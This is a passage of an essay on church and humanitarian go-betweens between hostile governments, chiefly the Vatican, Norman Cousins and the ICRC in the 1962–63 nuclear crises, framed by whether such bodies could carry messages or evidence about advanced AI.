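# Religious and humanitarian mediators between rival powers, and whether they could carry messages or evidence about advanced AI

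## What go-betweens do for hostile governments

Governments that refuse to deal with each other openly often turn to a third party to carry their messages, host their envoys or suggest a way out of a dispute. The third party is usually another state or the United Nations, but occasionally it is a church or a charity. Since the early 1960s, popes, Quakers, the Community of Sant'Egidio (a Catholic lay association based in Rome) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have all worked between governments or armies in this way. A go-between is any third party that passes messages between two sides, whether or not it also tries to settle their dispute. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up their own incident channel. It is an open question whether one of these bodies could carry crisis messages or evidence about advanced AI between the two countries.

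### Why rivals need somebody in between

Two governments often fail to reach a deal on their own, even when both would gain from it. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why states fight wars when some settlement would have left both of them better off. One reason is that each government has private information about its own strength and how much it is willing to risk. Each has a reason to misrepresent both, because a government that looks strong and stubborn gets better terms. Its rival knows this and discounts whatever it hears. Fearon's other reason is that a state may have no way to bind itself to keep a bargain.

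Fearon was writing about war, but the same difficulty arises in smaller matters. Suppose a warship strays into a rival's waters because its navigation failed, and its government wants the rival to believe this. A government that had sent the ship on purpose would give the same explanation, so the rival can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

Asking for talks also has drawbacks. Wanis-St. John points out in *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006) that a government that has denied its rival's right to exist, or has demanded a ceasefire before any meeting, makes a concession merely by sitting down in public. Leaders who do so anyway risk their reputations, their posts and sometimes their lives, according to Pruitt (2008) in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*. Secret contact lets leaders keep making hostile speeches while they find out whether the other side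 is serious. Gerry Adams, leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, kept up fiery public statements throughout a long secret exchange with the British government.

Secrecy also changes how people talk. Pruitt cites Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the secret Oslo talks of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Egeland estimated that the delegations at the public talks in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another, while the negotiators in Norway spent at least 90% of their waking hours negotiating. These are guesses by an interested participant, but the difference is plausible because delegates who expect their own supporters to hear about every sentence will make speeches to them.

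### Four jobs, and the diplomats' words for them

A go-between can do four things. It can carry messages, as Joseph Elder and other Quakers did in the 1980s between Sri Lanka's government and Tamil separatists (Quakers in the World, *International Mediation and Conciliation*). It can provide a place to meet, as Quakers did for all sides during the Troubles in Northern Ireland (Robertson, *What next for Quaker conciliation work?*). It can propose terms. Pope John Paul II suggested that Argentina and Chile govern a disputed area together, which Chile accepted and Argentina rejected (Magalhães, *Vaticano e mediação internacional*, 2025). It can also check whether the parties are keeping their agreements. In 1988 the United Nations sent military officers to Afghanistan and Pakistan to assist a representative whose duties included recommending how the parties could fully observe the Geneva agreements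 on Afghanistan (United Nations, *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States*, 1992).

Diplomatic terms do not correspond exactly to these jobs. *Good offices* means carrying messages between the parties and bringing them together, without proposing terms. The third party typically meets each side separately, passes its position to the other, and tries to get the two talking directly again. It may volunteer or the parties may invite it, but they must all accept it.

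*Mediation* goes further. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines it as a process in which a third party helps others, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict by developing agreements they can all accept. A mediator normally puts forward ideas of its own, but the parties are free to refuse them, and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, early treaties on settling disputes peacefully, treat a mediator's proposals only as advice.

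The distinction between good offices and mediation often blurs in practice. *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority*, published by UNU-CPR, a research centre of the United Nations University, acknowledges that good offices have no single internationally recognised definition. The Hague Conventions treat the two as more or less interchangeable, whereas under the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, a third party offering good offices steps back once the disputants resume direct talks. Real disputes seldom follow the Pact's distinction. In 1962 the American diplomat Ellsworth Bunker set out to help the Netherlands and Indonesia draft an agenda for talks on West New Guinea, but concluded that the secret meetings would have to work out the agreement itself.

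*Arbitration* is easier to define. The parties agree beforehand to accept a third party's decision, and they usually help to choose the arbitrators. The decision is legally binding, but a state can still reject it. Argentina rejected the 1977 arbitral award on the islands it disputed with Chile in the Beagle Channel, and the two countries then needed a mediator.

The terms *back channel* and *track two* describe how visible a conversation is and whether the people in it can speak for their governments. A back channel is a private line of communication that governments use alongside official diplomacy or in place of it. It can run directly between officials or pass through intermediaries. Pruitt traces one chain in Northern Ireland from Adams to John Hume, the leader of a moderate nationalist party, from Hume to officials of the Irish Republic, and from them to British officials. The public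 knew about some of these conversations but did not know that messages were travelling from one end of the chain to the other.

Track two is unofficial dialogue between people from opposing sides. The American diplomat Joseph Montville helped to introduce the term in a 1981 article, and in *Track Two Diplomacy* he repeats an earlier warning that such talks are no substitute for relations between governments. *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), from CIPS, a research centre in Ottawa, traces the practice to John Burton, a former Australian diplomat. In the early 1960s Burton began bringing together people who were close to power but did not make the decisions, on the theory that officials would only defend their positions. The organiser acted as a facilitator, helping participants to work out proposals without offering any. When officials attend in a private capacity, practitioners call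 the talks track 1.5.

Wanis-St. John distinguishes track two talks from back channels because track two participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. A secret track two meeting can become a back channel if its participants gain an official mandate. The Oslo talks roughly followed this course. Two university professors in close touch with the Israeli government represented it at the first five sessions, and officials led its delegation at the remaining seven.

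Good offices and mediation, in the ordinary sense, do not include checking facts. The nearest traditional procedure is *inquiry*, in which a commission establishes disputed facts and reports them to the parties or to the body that set it up. According to the United Nations handbook, the members should be specialists in the matter at hand. The early Hague commissions investigated incidents at sea, so they consisted mainly of senior naval officers and jurists. The parties normally split the cost equally. Under the 1907 convention, the report states the facts and leaves each government free to decide what to do about them, though governments can agree in advance to treat the findings as conclusive. *Verification* is narrower and means checking, with evidence the other side can rely on, that a party is keeping an agreement.

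### Why trust in a messenger is not trust in an inspector

Governments choosing someone to carry messages or host a meeting care most about secrecy. According to Pruitt, a good intermediary is known and trusted by the people it connects, has contacts with them that look unremarkable, and keeps secrets. Father Alec Reid, a Catholic priest who brought Hume and Adams together and linked Adams to both governments, gave no interviews until well after the 1998 peace agreement. Pruitt does not list neutrality, and Hume, a party leader with a large stake in the outcome, was hardly neutral. Technical knowledge is not on the list either. Someone who only has to repeat a message accurately can do without it, up to a point, but is more likely to garble a message they don't understand.

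Intermediaries may garble messages by hearing more flexibility than there is, and the principals, knowing this, may doubt even an accurate report. Pruitt's remedy is a second channel. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to check whether the PLO's representative was faithfully conveying the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat. A second channel also helps if the first is exposed. In 1993 a journalist discovered a British link with Martin McGuinness, Adams's lieutenant, and it had to close. The peace process survived because Hume and Reid were still carrying messages.

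A long secret exchange also carries the risk that the people left out may wreck the result. In Northern Ireland, nine years of private contact came before open negotiations that included most of the groups able to overturn an agreement. The Oslo talks lasted ten months and stayed secret until the end, and excluded militants on both sides helped to bring down the agreement. These are only two cases, and they differed in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason to treat a back channel as a way into official talks.

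Once a third party starts proposing terms, each side has to judge whether it is being treated fairly. The United Nations guidance calls for a balanced process run by a mediator with no material interest in the outcome. It also distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, since a mediator may openly stand for certain principles while treating both sides alike. A side that suspects bias can reject the proposal, which limits the damage from choosing a bad mediator. Scholars disagree about how impartial mediators need to be, if at all.

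A mistake in checking does more harm than a mistake in carrying messages, because a government that relies on a false assurance may find out too late that its rival was cheating. So it needs an inspector who can recognise a violation and will report it even when the accused party is furious. Reporting violations conflicts with what made the messenger acceptable. The same guidance advises mediators to minimise public criticism of the parties and avoid being associated with punitive measures against them, and it suggests that others may be better placed to help carry out an agreement. A go-between who starts reporting breaches may well lose the access that made it useful.

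### How the four bodies are built

The Holy See, the governing authority of the Catholic Church, is the only one of the four that deals with governments as a sovereign. People usually call it "the Vatican", but Vatican City is the territory, while the Holy See signs treaties and sends ambassadors. The Pope heads both, and the Secretary of State coordinates the offices under him. The Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026) reports that 184 states have diplomatic relations with the Holy See and that 93 embassies in Rome are accredited to it. The People's Republic of China is not among the 184 because the Holy See still recognises the government in Taipei. The Holy See's money comes from Catholics' donations, contributions from dioceses, and income from property and investments. Cardinals elect the Pope, and after that no parliament or electorate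 can overrule him. This allows great discretion, and a promise from the Pope commits the institution.

Sant'Egidio is a lay association recognised by the Catholic Church, with no embassies or sovereignty. Andrea Riccardi started it in Rome in 1968, when he was a student, as a group of young people who prayed together and worked with the poor. Most members still have ordinary jobs and volunteer their time, and private donations and grants, some from public bodies, support its projects. It owes the Church obedience in religious matters, but its members choose their own president and it runs its own peace work. Its lack of sovereignty can be an advantage for a rebel movement, whose leaders can visit without being received by a state. A government can tolerate the visit because it implies no recognition.

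The Quakers are even smaller and more loosely organised. In Britain and much of the United States they worship without clergy, although many American congregations have pastors. British Quakers answer to their yearly meeting, the assembly that governs the church, while the American Friends Service Committee, a separate charity, has its own board. Members' gifts and legacies pay for much of the work. Quaker conciliators have often accepted two conditions: nobody reveals their part in public, and they leave if either party stops finding them useful. They describe their attitude as *balanced partiality*, which means sympathising openly with both sides instead of keeping a distance from both. They have little to threaten or offer anyone, which Elder called "the power of the powerless". However, Robertson reports that a few years ago a Quaker group lacked the capacity to accept a request to support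 local peacebuilders in another conflict.

Of the four, only the ICRC has a mandate from the world's governments. Swiss citizens founded it in Geneva in 1863, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, give it tasks in wartime that include acting as a neutral intermediary. Its governing assembly consists of Swiss citizens who choose their own new members, so no government has a seat. But governments provide most of its funding through voluntary contributions, and for many years the United States gave the most. The ICRC stays out of all political, racial, religious and ideological controversies, which is a stricter neutrality than mediators are expected to keep.

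The ICRC works confidentially. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) sets out its guidelines for responding to breaches of the laws of war. When delegates learn of a violation, the ICRC first raises it privately with the party responsible. Its reports on visits to places of detention are only for the authorities it sends them to, who may not pass on any part. If private talks fail, the ICRC may quietly ask other governments to use their influence, or announce that its dialogue with a party is going badly without giving details. It condemns a party publicly only if four conditions hold: the violations are major and either repeated or likely to recur; its delegates saw them or reliable sources establish them; private efforts have failed; and publicity would help the victims.

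The ICRC (2016) defends this confidentiality in a memorandum, arguing that parties would shut its delegates out if they expected its findings to be used in court, and that staff who work without armed protection would be in more danger. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted the argument and held that the ICRC has an absolute right not to disclose such information. The rules of the International Criminal Court grant that privilege to the ICRC and to no other organisation.

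The ICRC is therefore about as safe a choice as exists for carrying messages, although it passes one party's complaints about breaches of the laws of war to the other only when the two have no other means of communication. It is poorly suited to checking claims. Under the 2005 rules, it will not act as a commission of inquiry and as a general rule takes no part in one. If all the parties ask, it may help them set up a commission by suggesting qualified people from outside its own ranks, provided that this does not endanger its reputation for neutrality. It will not even send delegates to record the effects of an attack without assurances that nobody will use their presence for political purposes.

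## Private messages and ship inspection in the nuclear crises of 1962 and 1963

In the autumn of 1962, the ICRC prepared to search Cuba-bound ships for nuclear weapons. During the same weeks, a Catholic priest and an American magazine editor opened a private channel between the Pope, the White House and the Kremlin. Within a few months, the editor was trying to ease a dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need.

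Both episodes grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American aircraft photographed them in mid-October 1962. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles.

### A papal appeal

The priest, Felix Morlion, was a Belgian Dominican who ran Pro Deo University in Rome. The editor, Norman Cousins, ran the *Saturday Review* and co-chaired SANE, an American committee that campaigned against nuclear tests. The fullest account of what they did is *The improbable triumvirate* (Cousins, 1971), a magazine article that Cousins published after Khrushchev's death and followed with a book of the same title.

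When Kennedy made his broadcast, Cousins was in Andover, Massachusetts, at the third in a series of unofficial meetings between Americans and Russians, of the kind now called track two talks. Morlion arrived at the height of the crisis and argued for involving Pope John XXIII, because each side might accept an outside proposal that it would reject, whatever its merits, if it came from the other side. He telephoned the Vatican and came back with a possible bargain in which Moscow would halt its military shipments and Washington would lift the blockade.

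Cousins rang Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who consulted the president. Kennedy welcomed the Pope's help but pointed out that the proposal would leave in place the missiles already in Cuba. A Soviet delegate telephoned Moscow and reported that Khrushchev found the proposal completely acceptable. The next day John XXIII issued a public appeal that mentioned neither the ships nor the blockade and urged statesmen to avoid any step that could lead to a holocaust. The private exchanges therefore changed what the Pope said. Without them he might have published terms that favoured Moscow, and Washington would have had to reject them publicly.

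According to The Tablet (2015), Kennedy quietly approached the Pope, but Cousins, who was on the telephone at the time, says Morlion started the contact.

The Pope's appeal had no clear effect on the outcome. Fischer (2001), in *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis*, uses American, Soviet and United Nations documents to explain the settlement without giving the Pope a role. Khrushchev had already ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back before they reached the blockade line. On 26 October he accepted a proposal by U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, to keep other Soviet ships out of the area. He and President Kennedy then struck the final bargain through direct messages. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and Attorney General, also privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey.

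Morlion's reasoning was still sound, and Kennedy reasoned similarly. On the night of 24 October, Kennedy discussed with an adviser whether U Thant might issue a second appeal to Khrushchev, and U Thant sent one the next day. Khrushchev later told Cousins that the Pope's words had been "a real ray of light", but Cousins had just come from the Vatican, and Khrushchev wanted better relations with it.

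### Cousins in Moscow and the release of Josyf Slipyj

Before the Andover meeting ended, Morlion asked the Soviet delegates whether Moscow would receive Cousins as an informal emissary from the Vatican. Dobrynin later telephoned to say that it would, and suggested 14 December. Because American law restricts private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments, Cousins told the White House about the trip, and Kennedy gave him a message of his own to carry. Cousins was to correct Khrushchev if he complained that Washington had no interest in reducing tension. In Rome, Monsignor Igino Cardinale, the Vatican's chief of protocol, insisted on total secrecy and warned that all sides would probably have to repudiate the mission if it became public.

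Cousins was acceptable partly because everyone involved could disown him. He was also known in Moscow, since the Soviet delegates had met with him at Andover. To make sure the translation was accurate, he asked for an interpreter he trusted, Oleg Bykov, and the two rehearsed for five hours the night before the meeting. They found about three dozen terms with no exact Russian equivalent and worked out how to explain each one.

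The Vatican's main request was the release of Josyf Slipyj, the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church and later a cardinal, whom the Soviet authorities had first imprisoned eighteen years earlier. Cardinal Augustin Bea, who handled the Church's relations with other Christians, wanted the release as a sign that further contact would be worthwhile. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev stiffened at the name, accused Slipyj of collaborating with the Germans, and predicted that a release would only produce headlines about communist torture. Cousins replied that the Pope wanted no propaganda, only a chance for the archbishop to live out his life in some distant seminary. Khrushchev said he would think about it, and two days after Cousins got home, Dobrynin told him that Slipyj would be freed.

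Cousins was one of several people working for Slipyj's release. In February 1963 Time magazine credited Bea, who had arranged a quiet meeting in late November between Cardinal Testa and two Russian Orthodox observers at the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops then under way in Rome. Testa reminded the observers that the Pope had disowned a protest by Ukrainian bishops against their presence, and then raised Slipyj's case. Schelkens's *From One Exile to Another*, which draws on the diaries of the Dutch priest Jan Willebrands, also gives some credit to Vitali Borovoj, one of the observers. Willebrands travelled to Moscow in early February to fetch Slipyj. It was Khrushchev who decided to free him, which Schelkens describes as a personal favour to the Pope.

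According to Schelkens, Khrushchev insisted that the press not cover Slipyj's release, and Willebrands and Cousins arranged an understanding that it would not. The Vatican's newspaper ran a minor article. Slipyj went to a monastery outside Rome, and a Ukrainian bishop in Canada complained in his diary that not even the Ukrainian clergy in Rome could see him. When Slipyj later asked the Council to create a Ukrainian patriarchate, the Vatican's Secretariat of State made it known that such talk should stop. The Holy See kept its line to Moscow open partly by setting aside the interests of the Ukrainian Catholics, whom it had first used the line to help.

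By March the Vatican had another channel to the Kremlin. Time's *Religion* column reported that John XXIII had received Aleksei Adzhubei, a Soviet newspaper editor who was Khrushchev's son-in-law and could carry a message straight to him.

Cousins's dates are shaky, but the substance of his account holds up better. He puts Kennedy's broadcast a day early, and his itinerary, counted from the departure date he gives, puts his meeting with Khrushchev about a week before 14 December. *Relations Between the Soviet Union and the Vatican, According to Soviet Documents* (Iancu, 2024) discusses a Soviet archival record of the meeting that deals mainly with Slipyj. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also noted what Cousins told him on his return, in the *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Several of Khrushchev's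 jokes appear in both Rusk's note and Cousins's article, but the context of one remark differs. In the note, Khrushchev says that his journalists "don't know how to handle good news" when Cousins complains about Soviet coverage of the Pope, whereas in the article he says it about a broadcast on Yugoslavia. Such a slip is harmless in an anecdote, but by the time Cousins reported to Rusk, the two governments were disagreeing over who had said what about a number.

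### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten

A complete ban on nuclear tests must cover underground explosions. Seismometers detect both these explosions and earthquakes, and with the instruments of 1962 nobody could reliably tell them all apart. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send teams each year to the sites of some unidentified events, but Khrushchev suspected that the teams would spy.

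The chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Washington based its figure on a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and 100 events gave 20 inspections. Better instruments then allowed Washington to ask for fewer.

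Arthur Dean had instructions not to name a lower number of inspections until Moscow again agreed to them in principle, as it had before reversing its position in November 1961. Until then he spoke of an "appropriate" number. In late October 1962 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasili Kuznetsov, asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, by invitation only, and two or three detection stations. Dean refused, but said Moscow would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted the principle of inspections.

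They met again in New York shortly after the American elections of early November. Kuznetsov read out, in English, a memorandum from Khrushchev that set two or three as the maximum. When Dean called this unacceptable, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean decided it was time to give a figure and told him eight to ten. Kuznetsov answered that in that case there could be no agreement.

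Six weeks later, on 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. Kennedy gathered from the letter that Khrushchev thought Dean had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding, and that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. This was well below the earlier American demand of twelve to twenty, so Kennedy had hoped that Khrushchev would come up from two or three by a similar amount. Khrushchev thought he was accepting American terms, but Kennedy took his offer as an opening bid.

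The mood was still good on the day Kennedy replied. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962), Dobrynin tells the American diplomat Averell Harriman over dinner that, now that Khrushchev has accepted inspection in principle, they differ only on the number of inspections. But the number had also become a matter of pride. In *Looking Back*, an essay on Cousins and the test ban, the historian Wittner explains that Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three inspections. Kennedy's reply made him look like a dupe to them.

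It is unclear where the lower number came from. Dean had a stake in the matter, since he wrote his account in February 1963 to rebut Kuznetsov, who had just told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had offered three stations and three inspections. Dean insisted that nobody could have misunderstood him, and a State Department colleague, Alex Akalovsky, was in the room in November. Yet Dean says the report he sent to Washington at the time described him pressing for eight to ten detection *stations*, and he does not mention inspections. He may simply have abbreviated. But the two sides were discussing two sets of numbers of about the same size in two languages, and anyone hoping for a hint could have found one in the earlier words "small" and "reasonable".

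Informal contacts made things worse. Cousins told Rusk that in Moscow, on Khrushchev's instructions, he had talked to a well-connected Russian named Zhukov. Zhukov claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three inspections would be enough, and said the Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". Rusk's note doesn't include Wiesner's side. Its chronology is also odd, because Zhukov complains that Kennedy has rejected the Soviet offer, but Kennedy rejected it in writing only after Cousins had left Moscow. Zhukov may have meant Dean's refusal in November, or Cousins may have mixed later news into his account.

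The same thing happened with the detection stations. In September 1962, Soviet and Western scientists discussed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on arms control. Khrushchev told Kennedy that the stations were a British proposal the United States had agreed to, but Kennedy had heard that the proposal was Soviet. He had to explain that the American scientists who signed the statement spoke only for themselves, that none had discussed it with responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. Private conversations helped each side learn what the other might accept, but officials in Moscow found it hard to tell an American's opinion from an American offer, particularly when the American worked in the White House.

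Both governments also had substantive reasons for their positions. Dean told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections a year would really amount to one, since the United States would never dare to use its last, and every use would start an argument about the rest. Khrushchev wrote in January that he thought inspections unnecessary and was allowing them only to get an agreement. Moscow also wanted to fix the number of inspections before the procedures, while London and Washington wanted to know how an inspection would work before they settled how many they needed.

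By April 1963 the Americans and British had lowered their request to seven inspections a year. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the gap as three inspections offered against seven requested. They suggested replacing the annual quota with one that covered several years, and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. The State Department told its ambassador to deny, if the question came up, that the United States had ever meant to suggest two to four inspections.

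### What Cousins carried in April

Cousins went back to the Soviet Union that month. According to Wittner, the administration badly needed him. Wittner writes that Rusk and other officials turned to Cousins and stressed his importance, and that Kennedy talked with him alone for 80 minutes on 12 March and telephoned him the day before he left. But officials seem less enthusiastic about him in the partial transcript of a White House recording, the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* and others. Rusk mentions that he has told Cousins to go strictly as a private citizen, and the Kennedy brothers guess that Khrushchev has agreed to see Cousins because he thinks him close to them. The group spends most of its time on other ways to reach Khrushchev. They consider sending Rusk, or sending Robert Kennedy under the pretence of a tour of universities,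 and they decide to revive the private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Both accounts can be accurate. A president who wants to be able to disown a messenger may well brief him at length and let the Secretary of State tell him that he represents nobody. Still, Cousins supplemented the other channels, which were working badly. Robert Kennedy had just read a long, angry message that Dobrynin had shown him, and said that it might have come from a man "who just came off Mars". Others in the room complained that they hadn't made their meaning clear to their own ambassador in Moscow, so he hadn't made it clear to the Russians.

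Khrushchev received Cousins at his country retreat and, by Wittner's account, was angry and suspicious, above all about the inspections. After six hours of talk, Khrushchev said that he accepted Kennedy's explanation of "an honest misunderstanding", but that the next move was Kennedy's. Wittner relies on Cousins's book for this. Cousins had no authority to change the American figure and no training in seismology, but he needed neither for his task, which was to persuade Khrushchev that Kennedy had not set out to trick him.

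If he succeeded, it was not apparent from the numbers. On 24 April the American and British ambassadors delivered the joint letter. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, cites unnamed sources who believed the proposed total was about 30 inspections over seven years, or a little over four a year. That would have brought the two sides within a couple of inspections of each other. The report also quotes Kennedy as saying he was not "overly sanguine" about an agreement.

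John XXIII had meanwhile said in public some of what Cousins was saying in private. On 11 April he issued *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), an encyclical, or papal teaching letter, addressed to all people of good will, not only Catholics. He called for a ban on nuclear weapons and disarmament under an effective system of mutual control. He thus endorsed the principle behind inspection but did not say how many inspections there should be. He also distinguished between an error and the person who holds it. Schelkens notes that this distinction, applied to communism, became central to Vatican policy, and it gave Catholics grounds for talking to Soviet officials without approving of their doctrine. The Pope died of cancer that June.

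### The June speech and the treaty

Cousins's influence is easiest to document in Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. On 30 April he wrote to Kennedy to propose a speech that would change the whole context of relations with Moscow, and the letter survives in Sorensen's papers. Kennedy had him talk to Sorensen, who, according to Wittner, drew on a draft by Cousins. Wittner also quotes another White House aide, Arthur Schlesinger, who thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. *A Stuttering, Nebbish Magazine Editor Secretly Negotiated a 1963 Deal*, a History on the Net podcast page about a biography of Cousins, says Cousins wrote the speech. American University's *Norman Cousins* says Sorensen wrote it with input from a small group, which fits the documents better.

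In the speech, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere and that high-level talks would open in Moscow. His April letter with Macmillan had already proposed sending senior envoys, so that idea did not depend on Cousins. On 25 July the negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Governments could detect the three prohibited kinds of test from a distance, so they no longer needed inspectors on each other's territory. The two sides never settled whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, because the treaty did not require any.

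Cousins did not solve the problem that took him to Moscow in April. Wittner credits him with a critical role in the treaty, and the case for this rests on the speech and on the public campaign he organised at home before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Other causes were stronger. An essay in The New York Review of Books cites the shock of the missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperation for relief from the cost of the arms race. Both leaders also told Cousins in late 1962 that they wanted a test ban, so he did not have to win either of them over.

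He was not neutral either, as he was an American who had campaigned against nuclear tests for years. The Soviet leadership does not seem to have minded, since his position on testing was close to theirs. Khrushchev gave him six hours because of his supposed friendship with the Kennedys.

### The Red Cross and the ships bound for Cuba

Fischer traces the ICRC's part in the crisis to the evening of 25 October 1962, when a senior ICRC official visited the United Nations office in Geneva and said that the ICRC's president, Léopold Boissier, wished to help U Thant in any way he could. The message reached New York on 26 October. That day U Thant told the Soviet delegate that Washington might suspend the blockade for two or three weeks if somebody could make sure that arriving ships carried no weapons. He suggested observers from neutral countries or the Red Cross. The documents show that U Thant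 made this proposal, and Fischer thinks Boissier's offer probably gave him the idea. Western journalists at the time wrongly assumed that Khrushchev had thought of the Red Cross to make an embarrassing inspection look humanitarian.

Ship inspection was a strange job for the ICRC, whose work was helping victims of war. The ICRC justified it with principles that the Red Cross movement had adopted only the year before, under which the duty to prevent suffering includes promoting peace.

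Kennedy and Khrushchev's bargain of 28 October gave the United Nations the job of confirming that the Soviet missiles were leaving Cuba. U Thant wanted the ICRC to make sure that no new ones arrived once the blockade ended. On 29 October Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister who was also arguing with Dean about test inspections, agreed that Red Cross representatives could board Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. He left the decision on searches in Cuban ports to Havana. The Americans also agreed, provided that all the inspectors were Swiss, and said that their reconnaissance flights would continue until there were inspections on the ground.

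Fidel Castro was furious that nobody had consulted him about the bargain. When U Thant flew to Havana on 30 October, Castro refused to admit United Nations inspectors to the missile sites or Red Cross inspectors to Cuban ports. He said that what the Soviet Union did with its own ships on the high seas was its own business. Searches at sea were therefore the only part of the scheme that all three governments would accept.

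Boissier had agreed in principle, provided that all three governments, including Cuba, made a formal request. On 31 October and 1 November the ICRC's governing committee argued over U Thant's request for about 30 inspectors, which some members wanted to reject outright. The committee eventually sent Paul Rüegger, a former ICRC president and a Swiss ambassador, to New York to settle the terms. He proposed that the ICRC recruit all the inspectors and station them on neutral ships, while the United Nations instructed and supervised them. The ICRC would bear no direct responsibility for the inspections, and inspectors who could not do their work would report this to the United Nations. Rüegger tried to lend the ICRC's good name to the searches while leaving others to make any accusations, which made sense for a body that normally keeps its findings confidential. The task was not technically hard,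 and a missile in a ship's hold is far easier to recognise than most of what an inspector of AI development would have to look for.

On 7 November the American delegates gave Rüegger a list of Swedish ships that he might charter. The Soviet delegate considered the blockade illegal and said inspections could replace it only until the last rocket had left Cuba, which he expected on 10 November. Cuba also confirmed on 7 November that it would not oppose searches outside its waters, but by then this hardly mattered, because Rüegger needed "a good week" to get his inspectors to work.

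The two superpowers had also found a quicker way to check that the missiles were leaving. On 4 November, with Castro still refusing inspectors, Soviet negotiators offered to hand over photographs of the dismantled sites and a shipping schedule. They suggested that US Navy ships could then come alongside the Soviet ships at sea and count the missiles, which the crews would carry on deck and uncover. The navy made its first inspection on 7 November, while Rüegger was still meeting with the delegations. For the longer term, the Americans relied on reconnaissance flights over Cuba, which Moscow tacitly tolerated. Rüegger had completed his terms of reference, but they no longer had a use, and he flew home on 10 November.

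Fischer attributes the failure to Castro's refusals and the Soviet deadline, both of which left the ICRC too little time. It had to recruit inspectors, charter ships and win the consent of three governments, one of which had reason to be difficult. The US Navy was already there, and its photographs had the advantage of coming from the government with most to fear from cheating.

Some people in Switzerland did not regret the outcome. The foreign minister had been uneasy about the plan, and the politician Willy Bretscher argued in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that a political operation would compromise the neutrality on which all the ICRC's other work depended. By contrast, the president of the French Red Cross, André François-Poncet, wanted a new Geneva Convention that would give the ICRC the job of monitoring a nuclear test ban, an issue on which Dean and Kuznetsov were then at odds. The ICRC's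 *Annual Report of the International Committee* for the year acknowledged that the mission lay outside its traditional work, but described the request as a sign of confidence in the organisation.

The argument led the ICRC to write down when it would accept such a mission again. It would do so only if there was a danger of nuclear war, the United Nations declared itself unable to act, the mission would be effective and fit Red Cross principles, and every party accepted the ICRC's conditions. The 1962 request probably would not have met these criteria, since the United Nations had never declared itself unable to act and was running the operation.

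## Quaker message-carriers in the conflicts of the 1960s

Norman Cousins got a hearing in Moscow because Soviet delegates had met him a few weeks earlier. The Quakers tried to make such acquaintances years in advance. In 1952 the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the Quaker charity in Philadelphia, held its first Conference for Diplomats. Quakers in the World's *Non-formal Diplomacy* counts 92 of these conferences by 1976, when the programme ended. The guests lived together for eight to fourteen days and discussed disarmament, refugees, human rights and new research in the social sciences. The archival description in SNAC's *American Friends Service Committee* says the guests were in mid-career and talked off the record. The organisers wanted contact across political divides, and their stated aims did not include settling disputes.

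Quakers in the World reports a 1970s estimate that a tenth of the diplomatic community had met one another through Quakers, but does not say who made it. Quakers such as Agatha Harrison also kept in touch with diplomats from the People's Republic of China, which had no seat at the United Nations until 1971.

The programme's value is easier to see in a single country. The American Friends Service Committee's *Nigeria/Biafra Relief Program*, a set of confidential papers from late 1968, counts nearly a hundred Nigerians who had taken part in AFSC conferences, seminars and other programmes. By then many of them held senior posts, some in Nigeria's government and some in Biafra, the region fighting to secede from Nigeria.

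### Balanced partiality in Berlin, India and Pakistan

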